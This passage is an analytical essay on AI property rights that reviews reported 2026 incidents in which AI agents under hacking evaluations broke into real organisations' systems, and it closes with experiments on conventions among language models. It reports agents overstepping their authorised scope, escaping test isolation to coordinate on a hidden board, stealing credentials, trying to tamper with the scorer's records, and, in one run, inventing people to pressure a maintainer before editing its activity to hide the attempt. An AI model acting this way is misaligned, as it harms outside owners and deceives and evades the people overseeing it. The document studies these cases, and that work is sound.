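Arguments about AI property rights rest largely on guesses about how AIs would treat other people's things, but some real cases came to light in the summer of 2026. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with computer tools, got into the systems of outside organisations while their developers or a government institute were testing their hacking skills. The testers had told the agents to attack other targets.

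An intruder may enter a place because it thinks the place is open to it, or it may know that it isn't and carry on anyway. Only the second intruder is disregarding the owner's claim. We can rarely tell which kind an animal is, but these agents write out much of their reasoning as they work, and the testers kept the records. The written reasoning may omit some of what drives an agent's behaviour, but it is far better evidence of what an intruder knew than Davies had for his butterflies.

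The people running these agents could switch them off, and did. The cases are therefore evidence of how agents are disposed to treat owners, but they are little evidence of what would restrain an agent that nobody could stop.

### Real targets taken for part of a test

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each agent's task was to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The agents were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

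Four of the runs involved the model Opus 4.7 and a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. The agents took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs the agent eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In two of these runs, the agent decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It is less clear what happened in the other two. Anthropic's description of the incident gives this explanation only for the first two runs, but its later analysis applies it to every run in which a model recognised a real system and kept going. If the later analysis is right, all four agents misjudged what they were allowed to attack, but if it is too generous, two of them knew the target was off limits and continued. Anthropic has withheld the transcripts to protect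 the organisations, so outsiders can't check which is true.

In another run, a model called Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was staged and never reconsidered. Part of its reasoning was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

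This was a mistake of fact that let the model continue. An agent that sincerely concludes from thin evidence that nobody owns what it wants can harm an owner as much as one that doesn't care who owns it. A single run can't show whether the model tends to make mistakes in its own favor. We would need to know whether it makes the opposite mistake as often, taking a simulated target for a real one and stopping unnecessarily.

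The third model, an internal research version, broke into one company's application and assumed for most of the run that the target was simulated. It then noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases don't establish a trend.

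Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest case also began with a test. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Some of them got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

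METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the intrusion.

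METR found many agents that had written in their transcripts that the intrusion wasn't an intended part of their task, and none that had concluded it was. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the agents may not have considered their actions cheating. One agent observed that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a third agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighs this against its goal.

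A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to touch anything that could shut down Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

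So most of these agents knew that the target wasn't open to them and continued anyway. They were mistaken about the value of the prize. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them and disqualify cheats. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in learning about the scorer, according to a count that METR didn't have time to check closely. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and gained nothing by robbing Hugging Face.

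Many of the agents had little to lose by breaking the rules. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that can't succeed honestly is in much the same position as Grafen's intruder with no hope of a vacant territory. Some agents that believed they were already disqualified volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs, and one reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Unlike a desperado, which fights for itself, they did this to help other agents.

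Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced this behavior. An agent trained this way may break into things because doing so was rewarded before, whether or not its task is hopeless. Both explanations could be true, and the transcripts don't show how much each contributed.

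The agents did take one enforcer seriously, the scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record. In the earlier notation, they thought the scorer's q was high and worked for days to lower it. Expecting to be caught led these agents to look for ways to hide the offence. They very rarely reasoned about hiding from people or about the chance that people would catch them.

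METR's evidence has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that its summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its questions with the investigators.

### A case in which the agent's beliefs are unclear

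The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone.

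In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity.

The agent covered its tracks, which suggests it expected somebody to object. But a model that believed it was in a realistic simulation might do the same, because deceiving a simulated maintainer would be part of the exercise. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its findings so far are mixed.

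AISI's findings also show that hopeless tasks don't fully explain this behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. In others, it targeted outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. They found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

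### Claims that the agents respected

While the agents were breaking into Hugging Face, they developed rules about each other's work. They named an "owner" for a shared file or project, and posted HOLD to keep others away from it and VETO to block a plan. METR counted 3,810 messages of this kind in about five days.

In one case, a file belonging to an agent, B, disappeared from a shared store, and B didn't answer messages. Another agent, D, had a copy. D considered whether replacing the file would be worse than leaving it missing, looked at how long others had waited in a similar case, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D put the copy in place. B later came back, thanked D and took charge again. B's claim held during its absence, but only for a limited time, like a claim to driftwood in Sugden's Yorkshire village.

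The agents sometimes treated the board's rules as the only ones that counted. One agent that had obtained credentials for an outside cloud service noted that there were no HOLDs on them and that the board didn't forbid their use, but it didn't ask what the service's owner would allow. Soares and Yudkowsky predicted something like this when they imagined AIs that respect each other's property but take from humans, as humans take eggs from hens.

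The board could also restrain its members on behalf of outsiders. An agent that wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset first asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied.

This is weaker evidence for an ownership convention among AIs than it may seem. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings. The agents mostly had the same goal, getting past the scorer, so one agent's success usually helped the rest, unlike in a contest. They may also have picked up holds and vetoes from records of human software teams, which use similar terms.

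Even when agents shared aims, the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. OpenAI quotes another agent's complaint that a group had ignored requests to pause. After some agents posted under the wrong names, at least 19 began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who was giving an order. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

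### What followed for the developers

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, notified law enforcement. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant.

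OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure. Anthropic's view fits the runs in which a model believed it was in a simulation, but fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well.

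The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has also opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). Axios reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, September 2026). If so, the intrusion didn't prompt it.

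The law has no way to punish AI agents, which own nothing and can't stand trial. An agent's written admission that an act is "arguably unauthorized" would be damning from an employee, but a prosecutor would still have to show what people at the company knew or should have known. Third-party enforcement therefore reaches an agent only through its developer, which can retrain it, watch it more closely or shut it down. A penalty on the company gives the agent no reason to hold back unless the developer trains it to care about the outcome.

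### Experiments on conventions among language models

Controlled experiments can test more directly whether language models form conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put LLM agents into groups of 24 or more. In each round, two agents separately chose a name from a short list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

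The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn the established one, and the size needed varied between models.

So models can reach an arbitrary convention without anyone directing them. Most of the random-colour groups in Fabbri and colleagues' study failed to, but they were playing a Hawk-Dove game, in which one side has to give way, whereas in the naming game any name that both agents choose is equally good for both.

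Elif Akata and colleagues studied something closer to that kind of conflict in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). One of their games has the same structure as Schelling's problem of heads and tails, but the players repeat it, so the obvious fair convention is to take turns. GPT-4, an older model, kept choosing its own preferred option and did badly with a partner that alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

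Neither experiment gave one side a prior claim to the prize. A test of the bourgeois rule would have to tell each model which side arrived first, and then swap the roles or replace arrival with a meaningless label. Models are trained on a great deal of text about human property, so owners might win because the models recognise the situation. Using a meaningless label would test whether they could settle on a rule they hadn't already learned.

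The researchers could then vary the intruder's strength. With V = 4 and C = 12, a model that cares only about its payoff should stop respecting ownership once it would win more than three fights in four. If it still gave way when it would win nine in ten, something other than the payoffs would be restraining it, such as a habit learned from human text. The Hugging Face agents are a reason not to count on such a habit, because they had the same kind of training text and mostly continued even though they recognised that the systems belonged to somebody else.
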